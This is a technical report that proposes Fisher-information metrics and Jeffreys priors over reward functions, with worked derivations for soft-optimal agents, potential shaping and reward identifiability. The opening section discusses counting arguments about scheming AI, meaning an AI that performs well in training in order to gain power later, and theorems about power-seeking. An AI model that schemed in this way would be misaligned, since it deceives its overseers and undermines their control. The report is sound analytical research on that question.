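# Fisher information metrics on reward functions and Jeffreys priors over goals

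## Rewards, policies and the problem of measuring goals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting to earn rewards. It represents a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action the agent can take in each situation. Two different reward functions can lead an agent to act in the same way. The Fisher information metric, a tool from statistics, measures how far apart two reward functions are by how much the resulting behaviour differs. The Jeffreys prior turns that measurement into a probability distribution over reward functions. This distribution is a candidate for how probable one kind of goal is, compared with another, before anyone has watched the agent act.

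Some arguments about AI rely on claims such as "most goals would lead an agent to scheme". This claim would be easy to check if there were only twelve possible goals. But reward functions form a continuum, so "most" has no meaning until someone specifies a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of goals a size. A flat measure, which gives equal weight to equal ranges of reward, depends on how the goals are described, because ranges that are equal in one description are unequal in another. The goals themselves don't determine which description is right.

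The best-known case is the counting argument for scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for getting power later. Models that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas schemers can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives them a reason to perform well in training. There are therefore more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, on which there just seem to be many ways to end up a schemer and the possibility deserves substantial probability. Critics reply that both versions depend on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. They apply the same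 argument to a neural network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. Practically none of the functions that fit those examples gets even half of the other sums right, so a flat count over functions implies that the network will fail on new sums, but real networks generalise. Defenders answer that nobody serious meant a flat measure over functions. That may be true, but they then need to say which measure they did mean.

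Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with an analogy. Suppose nobody knows whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food, and his area has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. The chance that Bob eats Chinese food tonight is 83% if we treat every restaurant as equally likely, but 33% if we treat every cuisine as equally likely.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to avoid using a measure over goals in their 2021 theorems on power-seeking. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, they take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states, and count how many shuffles favour one option over another. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and a state in the right-hand room at 1 will shut down, but if the two values are swapped, it will go to the room. If one option leads to a richer set of futures, at least as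 many shuffles favour it as favour the poorer one. Thorstad objects that this does not show how an agent with a particular goal will behave, or how easily it could have had a shuffled goal instead. He also shows that the count is fragile. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can count sheep for ever, most shuffles favour going there. Neither point refutes the theorems, but they do not yield a probability, which still requires a measure.

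### Agents, rewards and policies

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It receives the reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy over time produces a trajectory, a record of states and actions.

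The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. $Q^*$ is the value of an action when the agent acts optimally afterwards.

To get from a reward to a policy one also needs a model of the agent. The simplest model is an agent that always takes the best action, and for present purposes it is a bad one. Nudge the reward slightly and the optimal policy usually does not move at all; nudge it past a tie and the policy jumps. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, ran into this when they tried to fit rewards to observed behaviour by small steps. They smoothed the problem with a Boltzmann-rational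 agent, which picks better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(Q(s,b)/\lambda\right)}.$$

The temperature $\lambda$ sets how random the agent's choices are. If an agent chooses once between two actions, and the first gives one more unit of reward than the second, it takes the first 73% of the time at $\lambda = 1$. With a difference of five units, this rises to 99.3%, but if $\lambda$ is also raised to 5, it returns to 73%.

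The formula leaves open which values go into $Q$. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) distinguishes two common choices. The first uses $Q^*$, as if the agent expected to act perfectly from the next step on. The second uses the values of a soft-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy (the randomness) of its choices and values future states by the same objective. The two are the same for a single choice but differ over many steps.

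Once an agent model is specified, a flat measure on rewards favors some behavior over others. Lazzati and Metelli consider the most popular version, in which every reward is uniform between −1 and 1, and show that it makes some optimal policies more probable than others before any data arrive. The effect is even clearer for Boltzmann-rational agents. *Choosing priors for logit choice models* (2019) reports a simulation of a chooser with four options, one with utility fixed at zero and three with random utilities. As the standard deviation of the random utilities rose from 1 to 5 to 20, with 2,000 draws at each value, the simulated choosers increasingly put nearly all their probability on a single option. Describing the options by more attributes, up to 100, had the same effect. A prior that seems to assume little about goals can therefore imply that the agent almost certainly has a strong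 preference for one option.

### Fisher information and the Jeffreys prior

Let $p(x;\theta)$ be the probability of observing $x$ when the parameters are $\theta$. The Fisher information is the matrix

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)\; \nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)^{\top}\right].$$

Grosse (2013), in *Fisher information*, recommends starting from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence (as a log-likelihood ratio) that one observation gives for the true distribution over a rival. If the rival is a small step $\delta$ away, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F(\theta)\,\delta$. If the divergence is 0.01, reaching odds of 20 to 1 for the true distribution takes about 300 observations on average. The Fisher metric uses $\delta^{\top} F(\theta)\,\delta$ as the squared length of the step, so shorter steps take more data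 to detect.

The Jeffreys prior has density

$$p(\theta) \propto \sqrt{\det F(\theta)}.$$

Grosse pictures a small region around each point, containing the parameters that are about equally hard to distinguish from it. The region's volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det F}$, so the Jeffreys prior gives every such region the same probability, whatever its size in the chosen coordinates.

The coordinates then drop out. Let $\theta$ be a smooth, invertible function of new parameters $\varphi$, with matrix of derivatives $J = \partial\theta/\partial\varphi$. By the chain rule,

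$$F_\varphi = J^{\top} F_\theta\, J,$$

$$\sqrt{\det F_\varphi}\; d\varphi = \sqrt{\det F_\theta}\;\lvert\det J\rvert\; d\varphi = \sqrt{\det F_\theta}\; d\theta.$$

Two people who describe the same model in different coordinates therefore assign the same probability to the same set of possibilities. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) says that indifference lacks this property in continuous spaces. It also warns that the Jeffreys prior can be improper, meaning its total is infinite. For instance, if a parameter only shifts a distribution along the whole real line, the prior density is constant, and one has to check that the data make the final answer finite.

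### A coin in two coordinate systems

A coin illustrates the problem with a single parameter. Let $\theta$ be the probability of heads, and let $\gamma = \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$ be the log-odds (elsewhere in this report, $\gamma$ is the discount factor). Either one describes the coin completely. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) describes three standard priors for the equivalent case of two teams playing each other: flat in $\theta$, flat in $\gamma$, and Jeffreys. The prior that is flat in $\gamma$ is improper, so the table cuts it off at log-odds of ±10.

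| Prior | Density in $\theta$ | Density in $\gamma$ | Probability that one side comes up over 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in $\theta$ | $1$ | $\theta(1-\theta)$ | 20% |
| Flat in $\gamma$, cut off at ±10 | $\propto \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}$ | constant | 78% |
| Jeffreys | $\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}$ | $\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$ | 41% |

Two people who both claim to know nothing about the coin assign probabilities that differ by a factor of four to its being heavily biased. Moving the log-odds cut-off to ±100 raises the 78% to 98%, so even the person who prefers log-odds has to justify an arbitrary cut-off.

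The Jeffreys row follows from the Fisher information of a flip, which is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ in terms of $\theta$ and $\theta(1-\theta)$ in terms of $\gamma$. Normalising the square root of each gives two densities that describe the same distribution. The disagreement between priors soon shrinks with data. After ten heads in ten flips, the flat prior on $\theta$ gives a 92% chance of heads on the next flip, and the Jeffreys prior gives 95%. The flat prior on $\gamma$ without a cut-off gives no prediction, because its total is still infinite after ten heads and no tails.

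This does not make 41% the correct answer to a question about real coins. The Jeffreys prior does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but it does depend on the experiment. If the observer instead flips until the first head and records only the number of flips, the Fisher information becomes $1/(\theta^2(1-\theta))$ and the prior changes, although the coin is the same. This dependence matters a good deal for goals, because the "experiment" is an agent acting in a particular environment.

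### The proposal

An agent's single choice between two actions can be modelled as the flip of a biased coin. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the log-odds of the first action are $(r_1 - r_2)/\lambda$, the difference in reward divided by the temperature. The Jeffreys prior for the coin's bias therefore gives a prior over a very small space of goals, the possible reward differences. This prior is proper without any cut-off, and it puts half its probability on differences below about $1.76\,\lambda$ in magnitude, where the agent takes the higher-reward action less than 85% of the time.

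The proposal extends this to whole decision processes by treating the reward function as the parameter. Each reward function yields a policy, and each policy yields a probability distribution over trajectories. The Fisher information of that distribution with respect to the reward defines a volume, which serves as the prior. *On the minmax regret for statistical manifolds* (2020) describes the Jeffreys prior as a uniform distribution on the statistical model itself. Here, that means the prior is uniform over distinguishable behaviours, regardless of how the rewards are labelled.

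Jermyn (2005), in *Invariant Bayesian Estimation on Manifolds*, makes the general case for building a metric this way. He assumes that parameter values should be distinguished only by the probabilities they assign to data or by an explicit prior. Choosing a metric directly on the parameters would add a third source of information. Jermyn avoids this by pulling back the natural metric on the space of probability distributions, so that the length of a small step in the parameters is the length of the step it causes in the distributions. The metric this produces is the Fisher information.

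Someone who thinks they know which goals training tends to produce can accept all of this and still reject the Jeffreys prior. Jermyn's argument picks out a metric, and using its volume as one's beliefs is a further step, which he ties to "complete ignorance" of the parameter. The argument also assumes that every change in the parameters changes the distribution of the data. Rewards violate this assumption, because adding the same constant to $r_1$ and $r_2$ doesn't change the agent's choices. The determinant of the Fisher information matrix is therefore zero, and the formula must be modified before it gives any prior on full reward functions. A prior over behaviour in one environment also doesn't determine how many goals lead to scheming in another.

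Nobody appears to have published this prior over goals, though most of the parts exist. In econometrics, Poirier's *Jeffreys' prior for logit models* (1994) covers the one-step case, in which someone chooses among options. Work on the many-step case comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Neu and Szepesvári defined the distance between reward parameters using the policies they produce, but they used Euclidean distance between policies and only wanted to improve gradient steps. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the Fisher information of trajectories with respect to the parameters of a policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works it out with respect to the parameters of the reward, which gives the matrix the proposal needs, but does not turn it into a prior.

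Lazzati and Metelli's work is the closest in purpose. They show that the uniform prior on rewards is biased and construct replacements meant to favour no policy that an expert might demonstrate. These priors are uniform on sets of rewards defined by bounds on the value function and the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average), and they do not use Fisher information.

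## The Fisher metric on rewards of a Boltzmann-rational agent

The Fisher matrix for reward parameters comes from *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, May 2026), a paper about how many demonstrations it takes to recover a reward. The derivation shows which parts of an agent's behaviour carry information about its goal.

Take an agent that acts for $T$ steps and then stops. Its reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features:

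$$r_t(s,a) = \theta^{\top}\phi_t(s,a).$$

A feature is any number that depends on the time, state and action, such as coins picked up or fuel burned. The weight $\theta_i$ is how much the agent cares about feature $i$. This form can represent any table of rewards, because we can use one feature for each combination of time, state and action, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and then $\theta$ is the complete table. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) points out that if a neural network computes the reward, the gradient of its output with respect to its weights can stand in for $\phi$. However, these features change whenever the weights do.

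### From rewards to choices

The agent is soft-optimal, with a bonus of $\lambda$ times entropy. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the equations for an agent that discounts and never stops. With a finite horizon we can leave out the discount factor and work backwards from $V_{T+1} = 0$:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V_{t+1}(s')\right],$$

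$$V_t(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\left(Q_t(s,a)/\lambda\right),$$

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

$V_t(s)$ is the soft value of a state, a smoothed version of the maximum. It is never below the best $Q_t(s,a)$ and never more than $\lambda \log(\text{number of actions})$ above it. If a state has two actions, both with value zero, its soft value is $\lambda \log 2$, or about $0.69\lambda$, all of which comes from the entropy bonus. The last equation is the Boltzmann formula with $V_t$ as the normalising term.

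Economists arrived at the same policy from different assumptions. In the model that John Rust used in 1987 to study the replacement of bus engines, the agent always takes the best action, but each action carries an extra payoff that the observer can't see and that varies at random from one occasion to the next. Sanghvi and colleagues prove that if these payoffs follow the bell-like type I extreme value distribution, the observer sees exactly the soft-optimal choice probabilities. In this model $\lambda$ is the size of the hidden payoffs. The metric is the same under both interpretations because it depends only on the choice probabilities.

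### The gradient and the matrix

The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product of terms for the environment and terms for the agent:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so they disappear when we differentiate:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\nabla_\theta Q_t(s_t,a_t) - \nabla_\theta V_t(s_t)\right].$$

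Differentiating the equations for $Q_t$ and $V_t$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta Q_t(s,a) = \phi_t(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\nabla_\theta V_{t+1}(s')\right], \qquad \nabla_\theta V_t(s) = \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta Q_t(s,a).$$

These are the equations for adding up expected features. $\nabla_\theta Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected total of each feature from time $t$ onwards if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. $\nabla_\theta V_t(s)$ is the average of that total over the policy's choice of action. The entropy term has vanished. A change in $\theta$ also changes the agent's later choices, but those choices already maximise the soft objective, so a small shift in them has no first-order effect on its value.

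The difference between an action's value and the policy's average value in the same state is the action's advantage. Here there is one advantage for each feature, collected in a vector $A^{\phi}_t(s,a)$. If the feature is coins, the advantage is how many more coins the agent can expect after this action than it averages from this state. The gradient is then the summed feature advantage divided by the temperature:

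$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^{\phi}_t(s_t,a_t).$$

The Fisher information is the expected outer product of this vector with itself, meaning the matrix of products of every pair of its entries. Multiplying out the sum produces products of advantages at different times. These average to zero, because whatever has happened so far, the agent's average advantage at its next choice is zero by definition. Only the products at equal times remain:

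$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{\lambda^{2}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[A^{\phi}_t(s_t,a_t)\,A^{\phi}_t(s_t,a_t)^{\top}\right].$$

For a small step $\delta$ in the weights, the squared length is

$$\delta^{\top}F(\theta)\,\delta = \frac{1}{\lambda^{2}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\delta^{\top}A^{\phi}_t(s_t,a_t)\right)^{2}\right].$$

The change in reward, $\delta^{\top}\phi_t$, is itself a reward function. The formula averages how much the agent's choices affect this reward, over the states the agent visits. A change in reward therefore has a large length if the agent often faces choices that affect it. If none of the agent's choices affect it, its length is zero and it lies in the kernel of the matrix.

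If the agent discounts future rewards, the feature totals inside $A^{\phi}_t$ include the discount factor, but the sum over $t$ does not, because an observer sees late choices as clearly as early ones. An infinite trajectory would therefore usually give infinite Fisher information, which is a good reason to fix a finite horizon.

Suppose an agent at a fork can either stop, which ends the run with no reward, or go on to a room where it takes a coin or leaves it. Taking the coin gives reward $\theta$, and nothing else gives any reward. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\theta = 0$. The room has soft value $\log 2$ because the entropy bonus rewards having a choice, even though the coin is worth nothing. Stopping has soft value 0, so the agent goes on with probability $2/3$. Going on yields half a coin on average and stopping yields none, so the fork contributes $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2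 = \tfrac{1}{18}$ to the Fisher information. The room contributes $\tfrac{1}{4}$ when the agent reaches it, or $\tfrac{1}{6}$ on average, which brings the total to $\tfrac{2}{9}$.

We can check this by considering whole runs. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a soft-optimal agent picks each run with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{total reward}/\lambda)$. At $\theta = 0$ the three possible runs are equally likely, so the agent takes the coin with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the information about $\theta$ is $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{9}$.

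### Why luck drops out

In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) split the return of any trajectory into an average, a part due to the agent's actions, and a part due to the environment's transitions. In their example, two people each pick numbers for a fair lottery, and one wins. The winner's choice was no better than the loser's, so its advantage was zero and the difference in outcome was entirely luck.

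Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the split to soft-optimal agents. Define the luck at time $t$ as the soft value of the state the agent lands in, minus the value it could expect:

$$\ell_t = V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(s') \mid s_t,a_t\right].$$

Let $J^*(\theta)$ be the optimal soft value of the whole run before it begins, and let $\ell_0 = V_1(s_1) - J^*(\theta)$ be the luck of the starting state. Since $\lambda \log \pi_t = Q_t - V_t$, adding up over the run gives

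$$\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(s_t,a_t) - J^*(\theta) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t.$$

The probability of the agent's choices therefore depends on how much reward it collected after subtracting luck. The variance of the feature totals likewise splits into a part due to actions, which equals $\lambda^2 F$, and a part due to transitions.

Suppose the door to the room in the example sticks half the time, and that the run ends with nothing when it sticks. At $\theta = 0$ the agent now tries the door with probability 0.59. The number of coins it collects has variance 0.125, of which 0.088 is due to its choices and 0.037 to the door. The Fisher information equals the part due to its choices, 0.088.

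The environment still has a large effect on the Fisher information. The information was 0.222 when the door always opened, and it has fallen because the agent now reaches the room in 29% of runs instead of 67%. The outcome of each chance event itself adds no information about the agent's goal once we know what the agent chose.

An observer who records only the number of coins can't subtract the luck, and gets 0.0625 of information per run. With the reliable door, the same observer would lose no information, because the total is then a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the parameters. Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023) note in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance* that the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only Riemannian metric that stays the same when a sufficient statistic replaces the data. This is a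 reason to prefer it to other distances on behaviour. Comparing policies state by state, for example, requires deciding how much each state should count, whereas in the Fisher metric the probability of visiting a state determines its weight.

### Curvature and regret

Miyamoto and colleagues also give a second formula for the Fisher information, as minus the expected second derivative of the log-probability. Applied to the equation above, it needs almost no work. Total reward is linear in $\theta$, so its second derivative is zero. The luck terms average to zero whatever $\theta$ is, so their second derivatives do too. That leaves

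$$\nabla^2 J^*(\theta) = \lambda F(\theta).$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the optimal soft value is $\lambda$ times the Fisher matrix. This requires the reward to be linear in its parameters. A neural-network reward would add a term for the network's curvature.

The gradient of $J^*$ is the vector of expected feature totals, so the Hessian is also the rate at which those totals change with the weights. In the example with the reliable door, raising the coin's weight from 0 to 0.1 raises the expected number of coins by about 0.022. So the metric, which we defined by what an observer can detect, also measures how strongly the agent responds to incentives.

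A related identity holds for rewards that are far apart. Suppose the agent's true weights are $\theta$, but it follows the soft-optimal policy for some other weights $\theta'$. Its regret is how much of the soft objective it gives up:

$$J^*(\theta) - J(\theta, \pi_{\theta'}) = \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\theta'} \,\|\, P_{\theta}\right).$$

Here $J(\theta,\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under weights $\theta$, plus $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy. The identity follows from taking expectations under $\pi_{\theta'}$ of the equation for luck. The luck terms vanish, leaving the average log-probability that the policy for $\theta$ gives to the choices of the policy for $\theta'$. Adding the entropy of $\pi_{\theta'}$ turns this into a KL divergence.

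For a small reward difference $\delta$, the regret is about $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$, so two reward functions are close in the Fisher metric when an agent with one of them would lose little by acting on the other. For larger differences, the regret can differ from $\lambda$ times half the squared Fisher distance, because the KL divergence, unlike a distance, depends on direction. If an agent chooses once between two actions and values the first at $2\lambda$ more, its regret from flipping a fair coin instead is $0.43\lambda$. An indifferent agent that copies the first agent's policy has a regret of $0.33\lambda$. Half the squared Fisher distance between their reward functions, times $\lambda$, is $0.37\lambda$.

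The indifferent agent in this example loses no reward in the usual sense, and its regret consists entirely of lost entropy. The identity concerns the objective that makes the agent soft-optimal. If the agent's randomness is seen as error rather than as something it wants, the regret does not measure harm to its goals.

### How quickly an observer can learn the reward

If the metric measures what behaviour reveals, then the error of a good estimate should look the same everywhere when we measure it in the metric. This is roughly what Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove. They consider an observer who knows the environment and the temperature, watches $n$ independent runs, and picks the weights whose soft-optimal agent would collect the same feature totals on average. In a deterministic environment, with an expert who really is soft-optimal for some weights in the class, classical theory predicts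 for large $n$ that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\theta-\theta)^{\top}F(\theta)\,(\hat\theta-\theta)\right] \approx \frac{d}{n}.$$

With ten weights and 1,000 runs, the squared Fisher distance between the estimated and true weights is about 0.01, whatever the features, the temperature or the length of the run. The error in ordinary units of reward can vary widely with all three.

The paper's main theorem turns this into a guarantee for finite samples. Once $n$ passes a threshold, the squared error in this metric falls as $1/n$ with high probability. The guarantee requires every direction to have positive length, and the threshold is higher if some combination of weights hardly affects behaviour. A second theorem shows that, for any estimator, however small a neighbourhood of weights the observer starts with, it contains some weights for which the squared error is at least a constant times $d/n$,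 with probability at least one half, once $n$ is large. In the deterministic case, the two bounds have the same rate up to logarithmic factors, but their constants differ, and the one in the proof of the lower bound is about 0.00014.

A statistician would have expected most of this support for the metric, because Fisher information governs the error of good estimates in any sufficiently regular model. What is new is that the result holds for an agent acting over many steps, at finite sample sizes, and without assuming that the expert visits every state reasonably often. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning had errors falling only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The results are purely theoretical and do not show that real agents are soft-optimal.

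When transitions are random, an observer who matches feature totals treats luck as if it were choice, which makes the estimate less accurate. In the example with the sticking door, the squared error for large $n$ is 41% larger than necessary. Maximum likelihood avoids this extra error, at least for large samples, because it uses the choices themselves. However, its loss can be non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case with two states and two actions in which the loss is 1.29 at one reward function, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them, so a search that only moves downhill may get stuck. They leave open whether any method is both efficient with data and practical to compute. The maximum-likelihood result matters more here, since the metric measures the information in the data, not how hard it is to extract.

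### Two actions

The case of a single choice between two actions can be worked out completely. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the first action minus that of the second, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\lambda})$ be the probability of choosing the first. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so the advantages are $1-p$ and $-p$. The information is

$$F(\Delta) = \frac{p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2}{\lambda^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda^2}.$$

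| Reward gap $\Delta$ | Probability $p$ of the first action | Information, in units of $1/\lambda^2$ | Choices needed for a standard error of $\lambda/2$ | Fisher distance from $\Delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 0 |
| $\lambda$ | 73% | 0.197 | 20 | 0.48 |
| $2\lambda$ | 88% | 0.105 | 38 | 0.87 |
| $4\lambda$ | 98.2% | 0.018 | 226 | 1.30 |
| $8\lambda$ | 99.97% | 0.0003 | about 12,000 | 1.53 |

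An observer learns most about the size of a preference when the agent is nearly indifferent. At a reward gap of $8\lambda$, the agent takes the worse action about once in 3,000 choices, and the observer needs to see several such lapses to estimate the gap. Before the first lapse, the data look much the same for a gap of $8\lambda$ as for a gap of $80\lambda$.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general limit on how fast the metric can change from one reward function to another. In the two-action case, this limit implies that the information falls by at most a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) each time the reward gap grows by $\lambda$. For large gaps, the fall is very close to this limit.

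With a single parameter, the Fisher distance between two values is the integral of $\sqrt{F}$ between them. Since $dp/d\Delta = p(1-p)/\lambda$, the length of the whole line of reward gaps is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\lambda}\,d\Delta = \int_0^1\frac{dp}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \pi.$$

*The analytic dually flat space of the mixture family* (2021) represents each two-outcome distribution as a point on a circle of radius 2, with coordinates $2\sqrt{p}$ and $2\sqrt{1-p}$. Both coordinates are positive, so the possible distributions fill a quarter of the circle, which gives the total length of $\pi$. The temperature $\lambda$ does not affect this total. A lower $\lambda$ makes small reward gaps easier to detect, but it also makes the agent's choices nearly certain at smaller gaps.

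Because the length is finite, the Jeffreys prior for this case needs no cut-off, and there is a limit to how finely anyone can distinguish goals by watching. Observing $n$ choices multiplies the information by $n$ and all lengths by $\sqrt{n}$, so after 100 choices the entire line, from an overwhelming preference for one action to an overwhelming preference for the other, is only about 31 standard errors long. Weak preferences take up most of that length. In the single-choice metric, an agent that values the first action at $4\lambda$ more than the second and an agent that values it at four million $\lambda$ more are 0.27 apart, which is less than the distance between indifference and a gap of $\lambda$.

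## Rewards the metric cannot tell apart

In the two-action case, a single number stood for the whole goal: the difference between the two rewards. If we keep both rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, as parameters, the Fisher matrix is

$$F = \frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda^2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Fisher metric's determinant is zero for every pair of rewards, so the Jeffreys density is zero everywhere. This is worse than an improper prior, which data can sometimes make usable, because a density of zero stays zero after any amount of data.

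The same thing happens in every decision process if the parameters are the full table of rewards, because some changes to the table never affect behaviour. To repair the prior, we need a complete list of those changes. Suppose the agent discounts future rewards by $\gamma$ and plans over an infinite horizon, while an observer records only its first $T$ steps, which keeps the Fisher information finite.

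### Potential shaping

Engineers who train agents sometimes add extra rewards as hints, such as a small payment for getting closer to a target. A badly designed hint can change what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to hints of the wrong form, and found a form that is always safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add to the reward $r(s,a)$ the amount

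$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\Phi(s')\right] - \Phi(s).$$

Apart from the discount, this pays the agent for moving to a state with higher potential and charges it the same amount for moving back. Over a whole run the payments cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on where the agent starts, so none of its choices can affect it. Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. They also proved a converse: apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other change can make the agent's policy suboptimal in some environment. (For a Boltzmann-rational agent, multiplying the reward is visible, because it has the same effect as lowering the temperature.)

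Shaping also leaves a soft-optimal agent's policy unchanged, as Kang (2026) briefly proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Shaping lowers $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in state $s$, and so lowers the soft value $V(s)$ by the same amount. The equations linking $Q$ and $V$ still hold, and the policy stays the same because it depends only on $Q - V$. A shaping reward has zero advantage for every action, so a step in its direction has length zero under the metric.

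Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is potential shaping with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$, but only if the run never ends. In the earlier example, the agent at a fork can either stop or go on to a room with a coin. If every action gave an extra $c$, stopping would add $c$ to the total reward and going on would add $2c$ before discounting. The agent would stop less often, and an observer could detect the change. For this reason, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires the potential to be zero in any state where the run ends.

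### Unreachable states and rewards for luck

Behaviour also reveals nothing about rewards in situations that never arise. A soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability, so the only state-action pairs it cannot reach are those that the environment rules out or that lie more than $T$ steps away. Skalse and colleagues distinguish between knowing the agent's policy and watching its runs. The full policy gives some information about rewards in unreachable states, because it specifies what the agent would do there. The Fisher metric comes from runs, which don't contain this information.

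Some papers let the reward depend on the next state too, as $r(s,a,s')$. This allows another kind of change that the metric cannot detect. Suppose we replace a lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 1/100 with one that always pays 1. The expected reward is the same, so if the two tickets lead to otherwise identical futures, a soft-optimal agent buys the new ticket as often as the old one. Skalse and colleagues use the name *S′-redistribution*, where $S'$ is the next state, for any change that preserves the expected reward of each state and action. It is the reward-space counterpart of the earlier result that luck carries no information about the goal. Redistribution is impossible when the reward is written as $r(s,a)$, because each state and action then has only one reward.

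Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of runs exactly when some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and changes on unreachable transitions turns one into the other. They consider endless runs, but the same holds for the first $T$ steps if we count states the agent cannot reach in time as unreachable. The theorem also covers Boltzmann-rational agents that use the optimal values $Q^*$ instead of soft values. So in a given environment, rewards fall into the same behaviour classes (sets of rewards that lead to the same behaviour) for both kinds of agent.

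### One reward for each policy and value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe each behaviour class by an explicit formula. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Their theorem is that exactly one reward function has $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy and $v$ as its soft value:

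$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[v(s')\right].$$

The proof takes a few lines. If $\pi$ is soft-optimal with value $v$, the Boltzmann formula requires $Q(s,a) = v(s) + \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the immediate reward, so there is at most one candidate. To check that it works, put this $Q$ into the formula for the soft value:

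$$\lambda\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right) = v(s) + \lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = v(s).$$

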